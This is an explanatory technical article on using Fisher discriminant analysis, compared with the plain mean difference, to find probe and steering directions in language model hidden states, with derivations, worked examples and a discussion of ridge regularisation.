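# Fisher discriminant analysis as a way to find steering directions in language models

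## Hidden states, contrastive sets and steering by addition

Fisher discriminant analysis, published by Ronald Fisher in 1936, is a statistical method for separating two groups whose members are each described by several measurements. It finds the weighted sum of those measurements that puts the groups furthest apart relative to the variation within each group. Researchers use it on language models because a model computes thousands of numbers for every word it processes, and the weights in a weighted sum of those numbers define a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Such a direction can help detect whether a text shows some behaviour, such as flattery of the user. Researchers can also use it as a steering vector, adding it to the model's internal numbers while the model runs to strengthen or weaken the behaviour without changing the model's trained weights.

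Most steering vectors are the average internal state over texts that show the behaviour minus the average over texts that do not. Fisher's method adds a correction to this difference for the spread of the states around their averages.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how a language model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

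Each block adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total through the layers the residual stream. They commonly cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for this view of the model. The hidden state h is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. It is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all blocks so far, and it has d dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, for example, d is 4,096.

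Adding a vector to h can change one behaviour in an orderly way only if the model represents that behaviour along a direction in this space. The assumption that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses lies along a direction, from a weak form, in which some features do. The strong form has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is much harder to refute, and nearly all work on steering relies on it.

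Whether a direction exists also depends on how one defines the feature. The survey describes experiments on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to the model's hidden states reached only 62 to 75% accuracy in predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The choice of which classes to contrast therefore matters a good deal, even before any statistical method is applied.

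### From contrastive prompts to a push

To find a direction for a behaviour such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, a researcher first assembles two contrastive sets of texts, one showing the behaviour and the other showing its absence or opposite. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs instead, reasoning that the quirks of individual prompts would then average out. The method is still known by the name they gave it, contrastive activation addition.

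Their pairs consist of multiple-choice questions. Both members of a pair contain the same question and the same two options, and they differ only in the last token: one ends with the letter of the sycophantic answer, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers run the model on each text and record the hidden state at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. That leaves one vector per text. The mean difference is then

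δ = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻,

where the first sum runs over the n₊ sycophantic texts and the second over the n₋ others. When the texts come in pairs, averaging the differences within the pairs gives the same vector.

Panickssery and colleagues found that the recorded states in this design always separate by letter, "A" against "B", whatever the behaviour. If the sycophantic answer were "A" in most questions, δ would partly point from one letter to the other. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) removes this problem by ending both texts of a pair in the same answer token and recording the state one token earlier. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) leaves out the answers and contrasts a neutral question with the same question plus a wrong suggestion from the user, recording the state at the last token of the prompt.

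A text of fifty tokens has fifty hidden states at every layer, so one must choose which to use. The last token is a common choice because attention lets its hidden state draw on everything before it. Another is to average over all tokens of the model's answer, which suits traits that show in a whole reply more than in one word. These choices affect the vector's direction more than how well it steers. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, some recorded at an appended answer and some at the end of the prompt. The cosine similarity between two such vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. No prompt type clearly steered better than the others.

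Once the vector exists, steering takes one line. At the chosen layer the researcher replaces the hidden state by

h + αv,

where v is δ, or δ rescaled to length 1, and the number α sets the strength and the sign. The remaining layers then carry on from the shifted state. This is additive steering. In one demonstration Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 7B Chat that people should eat only dessert for all meals and asked what it thought. With twice the sycophancy vector added at layer 13, the model called it a great idea; with twice the vector subtracted, it declined to recommend such a diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

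That example makes the method look somewhat better than it is. On 50 held-out multiple-choice questions, the larger Llama 2 13B Chat gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.56, but adding it also lowered it, to 0.60. The same procedure worked as intended for hallucination, where the average was 0.42 with the vector subtracted, 0.54 without steering and 0.78 with the vector added. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* sensibly tries both positive and negative strengths on a development set, rather than assuming the sign, and keeps whichever improves the answers most.

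The value of α means little by itself, because papers scale their vectors differently. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescales v to length 1 before multiplying it by α, while Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference. Papers also differ in where they add the vector, some at every token and some only at the last token of the prompt. In all these variants, a larger α also causes unintended changes. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of multipliers because the quality of the text declined at large ones. The side effect of steering is the change it causes in the model's predictions on unrelated text, and any fair comparison of two directions has to take it into account.

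### Persona vectors

The most visible current use of this recipe is to find directions for character traits. Chen and colleagues introduced these directions in 2025 as persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination, starting from only a written description of the trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow the procedure closely. They write one set of prompts that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it, crossing 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the instruction, and let the model generate replies. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only replies that pass on both enter the sets. The researchers average the hidden state over the tokens of each reply, subtract the mean of one set from the mean of the other, and add the result during generation at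 a strength proportional to the typical length of a hidden state in that layer.

They applied this to saved checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and could extract working vectors after 0.22% of its pretraining. Vectors from these early checkpoints still steered the finished, instruction-tuned model, although their cosine similarity with the vector from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Together with the prompt comparison by Braun and colleagues, this suggests that quite different vectors can have enough in common to steer a model successfully. It leaves open whether another vector, computed from the same recorded states, would do better than the mean difference.

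Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and raised α in steps from 0 to 2.5. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy showed the largest gains. All nine traits that describe diligent work on tasks, such as resourcefulness, barely changed because both models already displayed them without steering. The method failed for evil in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil replies, which left no positive examples to average. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model did recover the trait. The scores call for some caution because gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, although its ratings followed a similar pattern to those of GPT-4.1-mini on the three traits compared.

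### Reading and changing

Besides steering a model, a direction can be used to detect a concept without changing anything in the model. A direction w used this way is called a probe. It gives each hidden state h a single score, the projection wᵀh, which is computed by multiplying each coordinate of h by the matching coordinate of w and adding the results. A high score suggests that the concept is present.

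Using a direction to read a concept and using it to steer the model require different tests. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), an audit of how language models handle geometric drawings, distinguishes between what information can be decoded from hidden states and whether modifying those states controls the output. A theoretical argument by Park and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues review, unifies the two uses, but only under a specially chosen way of measuring angles and only at the model's last layer. Steering usually happens in the middle layers, where the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it.

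Researchers commonly grade a probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a text drawn at random from the positive set scores higher than one drawn at random from the negative set. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC requires no threshold for what counts as a high score, and multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change it, so it depends only on the direction of w.

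### What the mean difference leaves out

Texts within one set differ in topic, length and wording, so their hidden states differ too. Variance measures this scatter along one coordinate as the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Covariance measures how two coordinates vary together. It is positive when texts above the mean on one coordinate tend to be above the mean on the other, negative when they tend to be below it, and zero when there is no linear trend. A covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The within-class covariance matrix, Σ_W, is computed from each hidden state's deviation from the mean of its own set, pooled over both sets.

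A two-dimensional example shows why this matters. Suppose each text is a point and each set forms a tall, thin cloud, with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 5 vertically. The centres of the clouds are 2 units apart horizontally and 4 units apart vertically. The mean difference points mostly upwards because the vertical gap is larger, but the clouds overlap heavily in that direction. If the clouds are Gaussian, projecting the points onto the mean difference gives an AUROC of about 0.76, whereas the horizontal coordinate alone gives 0.92, despite its smaller gap. The vertical gap is also harder to estimate. With 100 texts in each set, chance typically shifts the measured vertical gap by about 0.7 and the horizontal one by 0.14.

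Covariance also affects which direction best separates the sets. Suppose the centres now differ by 1 horizontally and not at all vertically, with both standard deviations equal to 1 and a covariance of 0.9, so that the clouds stretch along a rising diagonal. The mean difference is horizontal and again gives an AUROC of about 0.76. Subtracting 0.9 times the vertical coordinate from the horizontal one raises the AUROC to 0.95. The vertical coordinate has the same average in both sets, but it is correlated with the horizontal scatter within each set, so the subtraction cancels most of that scatter.

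The mean difference maximises the distance between the projected means of the two classes, but it "ignores how much the representations vary within each class", as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) write in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. *Selective Steering* (2026) is therefore only half right to describe it as the direction that "maximally separates" the classes. Under the Fisher criterion, the best direction separates the means while keeping the spread of each class small (*Who Moved My Z Boson?*, 2026). This Fisher direction is the mean difference corrected by Σ_W. Fisher discriminant analysis differs from Fisher information and Fisher–Rao geometry, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use in *FishBack* to measure how far a push moves the model's predicted distribution over next tokens.

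## The Fisher criterion and its closed-form solution

### Fisher's irises

The formula for the Fisher direction comes from *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (Fisher, 1936), which published the sepal and petal lengths and widths of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. To tell two species apart, Fisher chose the weighted sum of these four measurements that maximized the ratio of the difference between the species' means to the standard deviation within species. According to *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (Mardia, 2023), Fisher assumed no probability distribution for the measurements when he posed the problem. He used the normal distribution only to calculate how often the rule would misclassify a flower.

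Two of the four measurements are enough to show why a weighted sum helps. On average, the sepals of *Iris versicolor* are 0.93 cm longer and 0.66 cm narrower than those of *Iris setosa*. The ratio of the squared difference to the variance within species is 4.4 for length and 3.6 for width. Within each species, longer sepals tend to be wider, with a correlation of about 0.6, so length relative to width distinguishes the two species much better than length alone. The best weighted sum, the length minus 1.24 times the width, has a ratio of 19.9.

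### The criterion as a Rayleigh quotient

For hidden states the weighted sum is the projection wᵀh, and w has d entries instead of four. The projected means of the two contrastive sets differ by wᵀδ. If μ is the mean of the set to which h belongs, the projection of h deviates from the projected mean by wᵀ(h − μ), and the square of this deviation is wᵀ(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀw. Summing the matrices (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over all texts in both sets gives the within-class scatter matrix. Dividing that matrix by n₊ + n₋ − 2 gives Σ_W, so the projected variance within the classes is wᵀΣ_W w. The between-class scatter matrix is S_B = δδᵀ, and wᵀS_B w is the squared distance between the projected means. The Fisher criterion is the ratio of the two:

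J(w) = (wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w) = (wᵀS_B w) / (wᵀΣ_W w).

The Fisher criterion J is a Rayleigh quotient, a ratio of two quadratic forms in the same vector. Ellis's lecture notes on linear data analysis, *Patterns* (2024), present J as a way to combine the goals of large scatter between the classes and small scatter within them, which can conflict. J is the square of the ratio that Fisher used in 1936, so the same direction maximises J and Fisher's ratio.

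Definitions of the two matrices vary. Ellis builds S_B from the deviations of the class means from the overall mean and doesn't divide the scatter by the number of observations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, apply the criterion to the activations of language models that solve mathematical problems, and they add the covariance matrices of the two classes instead of averaging them. If the classes have the same number of observations, these choices only multiply J by a constant, and the best direction stays the same. Because of these differences in definition, values of J from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same data.

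### Two derivations

Suppose first that Σ_W has an inverse, which requires some within-class variance in every direction (and therefore more texts than dimensions). One can then find the best direction by setting the gradient of J to zero. Write a = wᵀδ for the projected gap and b = wᵀΣ_W w for the projected variance, so that J = a²/b. The gradient of a² is 2aδ and the gradient of b is 2Σ_W w. By the quotient rule,

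∇J = (2a/b²)(bδ − aΣ_W w).

This is zero in two cases. If a = 0, the projected means coincide and J has its lowest possible value, zero. Otherwise Σ_W w = (b/a)δ, and multiplying both sides by Σ_W⁻¹ gives

w = (b/a) Σ_W⁻¹δ, or w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹δ.

Σ_W⁻¹δ maximizes J, though the zero gradient alone doesn't prove it. J doesn't depend on the length of w, so we only need to compare vectors of length 1, and a continuous function on that set must reach a maximum. The gradient is zero at that maximum, and Σ_W⁻¹δ is the only vector, up to length and sign, where the gradient is zero and J is above zero.

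A second derivation needs no calculus and explains better where the inverse comes from. It starts by whitening the data, which means changing coordinates so that the within-class scatter is the same in all directions. Let Σ_W^(−1/2) be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ_W⁻¹. If one replaces every hidden state h by Σ_W^(−1/2)h, the within-class covariance becomes the identity matrix and the mean difference becomes z = Σ_W^(−1/2)δ. Now let u = Σ_W^(1/2)w. Then wᵀδ = uᵀz and wᵀΣ_W w = uᵀu, so

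J = (uᵀz)² / (uᵀu).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (uᵀz)² is at most (uᵀu)(zᵀz), with equality only if u is a multiple of z. The largest possible J is therefore zᵀz, and the best w is Σ_W^(−1/2)z = Σ_W⁻¹δ.

In whitened coordinates, the mean difference is the best direction. The factor Σ_W^(−1/2) appears twice, first to whiten the mean difference and then to convert the result into weights for the original hidden states.

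### The eigenvalue form

Textbooks often present the solution as an eigenvalue problem. Ellis sets the gradient to zero without using the special form of S_B and arrives at

S_B w = ρΣ_W w,

where ρ is the value of J at w. This is a generalised eigenproblem, with a matrix on both sides. Multiplying by Σ_W⁻¹ turns it into an ordinary one, and the best direction is the eigenvector of Σ_W⁻¹S_B with the largest eigenvalue. Mardia credits this form to a 1951 paper by Bryan, fifteen years after Fisher's. It also covers more than two classes, for which no single δ exists.

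With two classes, the eigenvalue equation has a closed-form solution. S_B = δδᵀ has rank one, so the left-hand side, δ(δᵀw), is always a multiple of δ. For any nonzero ρ, this gives w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹δ, with eigenvalue δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ. The other d − 1 eigenvalues are zero, and their eigenvectors are the directions along which the two class means have the same projection. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, one can therefore compute the Fisher direction by solving one system of linear equations, Σ_W w = δ.

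Σ_W⁻¹S_B is generally not symmetric, and Ellis notes that the mathematician Gilbert Strang recommends computing with Σ_W^(−1/2)S_BΣ_W^(−1/2) instead. For two classes, this matrix is zzᵀ, the between-class scatter of the whitened data. Its leading eigenvector is therefore z, and multiplying z by Σ_W^(−1/2) gives w.

### The maximum, and what it leaves free

Substituting w = Σ_W⁻¹δ into the criterion gives its maximum:

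J_max = (δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ)² / (δᵀΣ_W⁻¹Σ_WΣ_W⁻¹δ) = δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ.

J_max is the squared Mahalanobis length of δ, where length is measured in units of the data's own spread. In *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements* (1938), Fisher linked his method to P. C. Mahalanobis's distance measure and to a significance test that Harold Hotelling had published in 1931. Hotelling's test statistic T² is J_max times n₊n₋/(n₊ + n₋). Calculated from the figures Fisher reports for setosa and versicolor, J_max is about 103 with all four measurements and 19.9 with only the two sepal measurements.

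Any other direction v reaches only a fraction J(v)/J_max = r² of the maximum, where r is the correlation within the classes between the scores vᵀh and wᵀh. Fisher used this correlation in 1938 to test whether the data rule out a proposed direction. For the 100 irises, his test at the 1% level rejects any direction with r below about 0.998. Four measurements on each of 100 flowers therefore determine the direction very precisely, but researchers working with thousands of dimensions don't have this precision.

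J does not determine the length or sign of w. Multiplying w by a nonzero number c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c², so w, 10w and −w all have the same J. The formula w = Σ_W⁻¹δ fixes the sign, because it makes wᵀδ equal to J_max, which is positive, so the positive set scores higher on average. The formula also sets a length, but that length is a poor guide to steering strength, because dividing all hidden states by 10 would make δ ten times shorter and Σ_W⁻¹δ ten times longer.

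If we apply any invertible linear transformation to the hidden states and recompute w, every text's score along w stays the same, and so does J_max. Scores along the mean difference δ can change under such a transformation, so stretching one coordinate can affect how well δ separates the sets, even though the data contain the same information.

### A worked example

Suppose that hidden states had only two dimensions, with

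δ = (2, 1) and Σ_W = diag(4, 0.25).

The first coordinate has a larger gap between the means but a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Because Σ_W is diagonal, inverting it only requires dividing each entry of δ by the matching variance:

w = Σ_W⁻¹δ = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4).

Most of the weight has moved to the second coordinate. The table compares four directions and lists the AUROC each would give as a probe if both classes were Gaussian.

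| Direction | Projected gap | Projected variance | J | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Second coordinate, (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Mean difference, (2, 1) | 5 | 16.25 | 1.54 | 0.81 |
| Fisher direction, (0.5, 4) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.94 |

The mean difference separates the classes less well than the second coordinate alone because it gives twice as much weight to the noisy first coordinate, which contributes 16 of the 16.25 units of variance along that direction. The Fisher direction still gives the first coordinate a small weight because it holds some information about the class. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, J_max is the sum of the values for the single coordinates, here 1 + 4 = 5.

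The cosine of the angle between δ and w is 5/(√5 × √16.25) ≈ 0.55, so they are about 56° apart. Whitening halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, which turns δ into z = (1, 2). In the new coordinates, the criterion reaches its maximum along the mean difference z itself, and J_max equals the squared length of z, which is 5.

The same formula applies when coordinates are correlated, but it requires a full matrix inverse. In the earlier example of two clouds along a rising diagonal, Σ_W⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.9), the subtraction that cancelled most of the scatter. J rises from 1 to 5.3.

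### When the mean difference is already the Fisher direction

The two directions coincide exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ_W. Coinciding means that Σ_W⁻¹δ = cδ for some nonzero number c. Multiplying both sides by Σ_W and dividing by c gives the eigenvector equation Σ_W δ = (1/c)δ, and the steps also work in reverse. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) state this condition as a lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*.

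The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the principal axes of the cloud of points, so the condition is that the means differ along one of these axes. When the spread is equal in all directions, Σ_W is a multiple of the identity matrix and every vector is an eigenvector, so any mean difference meets the condition. In the worked example, a mean difference of (2, 0) or (0, 1) would already be optimal, even though one variance is sixteen times the other.

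If δ has components along several axes, the Fisher direction divides each component by the within-class variance along that axis. If δᵢ is the component along the i-th axis and σᵢ² is the variance, then the components of w are δᵢ/σᵢ², and J_max is the sum of δᵢ²/σᵢ² over the axes. An axis with a tiny δᵢ can therefore get a large weight if σᵢ² is smaller still.

The maximum angle between the two directions depends on the condition number κ of Σ_W, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Pham and colleagues give a lower bound of 1/κ for the cosine of this angle and describe the directions as strongly aligned whenever κ is bounded. This overstates the alignment, since κ is 16 in the worked example, which doesn't seem extreme, and the angle is already 56°. The Kantorovich inequality gives a sharper lower bound on the cosine, 2√κ/(1 + κ), which allows angles of up to 62° for κ = 16. It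 guarantees a cosine of at least 0.9 only if κ is about 2.5 or less.

Hidden states are unlikely to be that uniform. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of the mean difference in their experiments to extreme anisotropy, meaning that a few uninformative dimensions hold most of the variance. Anisotropy alone doesn't determine how much the correction matters, since δ could still lie near one axis. With thousands of axes and a δ computed from ordinary texts, δ is very unlikely to lie exactly along one of them, but the angle still needs to be measured for each pair of sets.

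### Bayes, least squares and logistic regression

Several other methods lead to the same direction. The Bayes-optimal classifier assigns each hidden state to the class that is more probable given h, and no other rule makes fewer errors on average. Suppose that both classes are Gaussian, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance matrix Σ_W, and that the positive class has prior probability π. The logarithm of each class's density contains the term −½hᵀΣ_W⁻¹h. Because the term is identical for both classes, it cancels from the difference, and the log-odds of the positive class are

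log(π/(1 − π)) + δᵀΣ_W⁻¹(h − m),

where m is the midpoint between the means. The only way in which h enters is through its projection onto Σ_W⁻¹δ. Under these assumptions a single direction holds everything that the hidden state can reveal about the class, and no nonlinear classifier, however large, could do better.

With equal priors, the threshold lies midway between the projected class means, and the error rate is Φ(−½√J_max), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives an error rate of 13% in the worked example, compared with 27% for a midpoint threshold after projecting onto the mean difference.

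The length of Σ_W⁻¹δ is meaningful here because an increase of 1 in the score wᵀh raises the log-odds by 1. With equal priors, a state at the positive mean of the worked example has log-odds of 2.5, or a 92% probability of belonging to the positive class. These probabilities depend on the Gaussian assumption, which isn't needed to derive the direction from J.

Least squares gives the same direction without any assumption about distributions, as Fisher showed in 1938. He gave each object a numerical label, n₋/(n₊ + n₋) in the first class and −n₊/(n₊ + n₋) in the second, so that the labels average zero and differ by 1 between the classes. He then fitted an ordinary linear regression to predict the label from the measurements. With k = n₊n₋/(n₊ + n₋) and S_W for the within-class scatter matrix, the regression coefficients b satisfy

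(S_W + kδδᵀ)b = kδ.

The matrix in brackets is the total scatter around the overall mean. Moving the second term to the right-hand side gives S_W b = k(1 − δᵀb)δ. The expression in front of δ is a number, so b ∝ S_W⁻¹δ, which is the Fisher direction. Using any other pair of labels, such as 1 and 0, changes only the scale and the intercept. Ordinary regression software can therefore compute the Fisher direction. Replacing Σ_W with the total covariance also leaves the direction unchanged, although it changes the value of J.

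In this derivation, δᵀb is R², the share of the variation in the labels that the regression accounts for. It is about 0.96 for setosa and versicolor. For two large sets of equal size, R² is J_max/(J_max + 4), so it contains the same information as J_max on a scale from 0 to 1.

Logistic regression models the log-odds as a linear function, bᵀh plus a constant, and chooses b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the true log-odds have this form with b = Σ_W⁻¹δ, so the fitted direction approaches the Fisher direction as the number of texts grows. On other data the two can differ. A text far out on the correct side of the boundary has almost no influence on the logistic fit, but in Fisher's method it still shifts the class mean and inflates the covariance. Logistic regression can therefore handle outliers better, but it needs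 more texts to reach the same precision when the Gaussian assumptions hold. It also has no finite solution if a hyperplane separates the sets perfectly, because lengthening a separating b always improves the fit. Researchers usually prevent this by adding a penalty on the length of b, which also affects the direction.

### Classes with different covariances

The irises violate the assumption of a shared covariance. Mardia tested the skewness and kurtosis of each species and found no significant departure from a normal distribution, but the variance of petal length is seven times as large in versicolor as in setosa. Contrastive sets of texts can easily differ in variance too, for example if replies that show a trait are more alike than replies that don't.

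If the covariance matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋ differ, the quadratic terms in the log-odds no longer cancel, leaving ½hᵀ(Σ₋⁻¹ − Σ₊⁻¹)h. The boundary between the classes is then curved, and the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest depends on the hidden state h. The Fisher direction is no longer Bayes-optimal, and it may not even be the best direction for a linear rule with a single threshold. The best direction for such a rule generally comes from the same formula with unequal weights on Σ₊ and Σ₋.

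If both classes are Gaussian, (Σ₊ + Σ₋)⁻¹δ maximises the AUROC among all directions, whether or not the covariances are equal. The difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative text has mean wᵀδ and variance wᵀ(Σ₊ + Σ₋)w, so the AUROC is Φ(wᵀδ / √(wᵀ(Σ₊ + Σ₋)w)), which is largest in this direction. Wang and colleagues use this unweighted sum of the two covariances. Pooling over all texts gives the same direction when the two sets are of equal size, but with 900 positive and 100 negative texts, Σ_W would weight the positive class's covariance about nine times as heavily as the negative class's.

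No version of the formula can find a useful direction when the classes differ only in their spread. Suppose a single coordinate has mean zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other. Then δ and J are both zero, and the AUROC is 0.5, yet a rule based on distance from zero would classify 74% of cases correctly. Pham and colleagues allow for this case in a theoretical model of hidden states, in which each feature has its own mean and variance in each class. The mean difference doesn't capture differences in variance, and correcting it by Σ_W can't recover them, because Σ_W pools the two class covariances into one matrix.

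## Estimating the direction with fewer examples than dimensions

The formula w = Σ_W⁻¹δ requires Σ_W, which researchers usually estimate from far fewer texts than the model has dimensions. Each of the n texts contributes one deviation from its class mean, but the deviations within each class add up to zero, so at most n − 2 of them are linearly independent. The estimated Σ_W therefore has rank at most n − 2. With 500 texts and 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,598 of its eigenvalues are zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula cannot be used.

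### Underestimated variances

Having more texts than dimensions makes Σ_W invertible but not accurate. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the direction in which the sampled texts vary least, which is partly due to chance, so the smallest eigenvalues are usually too small. The largest are usually too large for the same reason. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many texts as dimensions, random matrix theory predicts sample eigenvalues between about 0.09 and 2.9. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, compare estimating the covariance matrix of 100 variables from 200 observations to estimating the variance of a single variable from two observations.

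Inversion makes this worse because it divides by these variances. *Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Friedman, 1988) points out that underestimated variances can greatly exaggerate the importance of the axes with the least variance. Suppose the worked example with δ = (2, 1) and variances of 4 and 0.25 had a third axis, with a true variance of 0.25 and no true difference between the classes. In a small sample, the means might differ by 0.1 along this axis by chance, and the estimated variance might be only 0.01. The third axis would then get a weight of 0.1/0.01 = 10, while the second axis, the better of the original two, has a weight of 4. J on new texts would fall from 5 to 0.83, below the 1.54 of the plain mean difference.

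For Gaussian data, a covariance matrix estimated from n texts gives a direction that keeps, on average, only about 1 − d/n of J_max, even with the exact δ. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, using 8,192 texts would lose about half of J_max, and keeping 90% would take about 41,000 texts.

### A ridge term close to zero

The simplest repair is to add a positive number λ, the ridge term, to every diagonal entry of Σ_W. All eigenvalues rise by λ, so the matrix has an inverse, and the direction becomes

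w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix. A tiny λ looks like the most faithful choice, but if Σ_W is singular, it doesn't lead to the Fisher direction. Let v₁, v₂, … be the eigenvectors of Σ_W with positive eigenvalues e₁, e₂, …, and let V be the matrix with these eigenvectors as columns. They span all the within-class deviations in the training texts. Sadeghi and Becker split δ into a part inside this span and a part outside it:

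λ(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ = Σₖ [λ/(eₖ + λ)] (vₖᵀδ)vₖ + (I − VVᵀ)δ,

where the sum runs over the eigenvectors vₖ. As λ approaches zero, every factor λ/(eₖ + λ) goes to zero too. What remains is (I − VVᵀ)δ, the part of δ outside the span of the within-class deviations.

Along this direction, all positive training texts have the same score and all negative ones share a different score, so the within-class variance is zero, J is infinite and the AUROC is 1. This is very weak evidence that the direction captures the concept, because with no more than d + 1 texts, a direction that separates the classes this well generally exists even if the labels are random. New texts deviate from their class means in directions that the training texts didn't cover, so their scores vary within each class.

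The direction may still work on new texts. If the variance were equal in all directions, 500 texts would span only about 12% of the dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the direction would stay close to δ. When a few directions account for most of the variance, even a small sample can identify them, and removing them may help, but doing so also removes any part of the concept that lies along them.

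Numerical software often offers the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse for singular matrices. It inverts the positive eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero, so it keeps only the part of δ in the span of the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) proved that for two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the worst-case error rate of this method approaches 50%, the rate of random guessing, as d/n grows without limit. This happens even when the true covariance matrix is well conditioned. The proof considers a true Σ_W with equal variance in all directions. The sample eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues then point in random directions, and together they capture only about n/d of the squared length of δ.

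In that case the near-zero ridge limit would keep nearly all of δ, so the theorem gives more reason to distrust the pseudo-inverse than to distrust ridge terms. In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, Dobriban and Wager (2015) studied the ridge version in an average case instead of the worst case, with the class differences spread at random over many coordinates. They found that a mild ridge term did "strikingly well" in several settings. They also simulated two covariance structures with similar condition numbers, adjusting the means so that the optimal error rate was 1% in both. The ridge version made far more errors on one than on the other, so the condition number is a poor guide to how many texts one needs.

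### From the Fisher direction to the mean difference

Larger values of λ connect the two directions that this subject is about. Along each principal axis, the Fisher direction's component δᵢ/σᵢ² becomes, up to a common factor,

δᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ).

On axes where σᵢ² is much larger than λ, this hardly changes the weight. On axes where σᵢ² is much smaller, the denominator is nearly constant, so the components keep the proportions they have in δ. For an invertible Σ_W, w_λ therefore starts at the Fisher direction when λ = 0 and approaches the mean difference as λ goes to infinity. In between, w_λ maximises

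(wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w + λwᵀw),

which is the Fisher criterion after adding independent noise of variance λ to every coordinate of the hidden states.

The numerical value of λ means little without a unit. Multiplying all hidden states by 10 multiplies Σ_W by 100, so λ must also grow by a factor of 100 to give the same direction. The natural unit is

τ = tr(Σ_W)/d,

where the trace tr(Σ_W) is the sum of the diagonal entries, so that τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. Sadeghi and Becker found a τ of about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and of 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. A ridge term of 1 would practically erase the covariance correction in the first model and be negligible next to the average variance in the second. Pham and colleagues used a fixed λ of 0.0001 when they found that the Fisher direction steered worse overall than the mean difference, and they suspected, without testing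 it, that they had too few texts.

In the two-dimensional worked example, τ = (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125. Setting λ = τ gives a direction proportional to (2/6.125, 1/2.375) ≈ (0.33, 0.42), which is about 26° from δ and has a J of about 2.45.

| λ | Angle to δ | J | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher direction) | 56° | 5.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.1τ | 51° | 4.68 | 0.94 |
| τ | 26° | 2.45 | 0.87 |
| 10τ | 4° | 1.64 | 0.82 |
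| ∞ (mean difference) | 0° | 1.54 | 0.81 |

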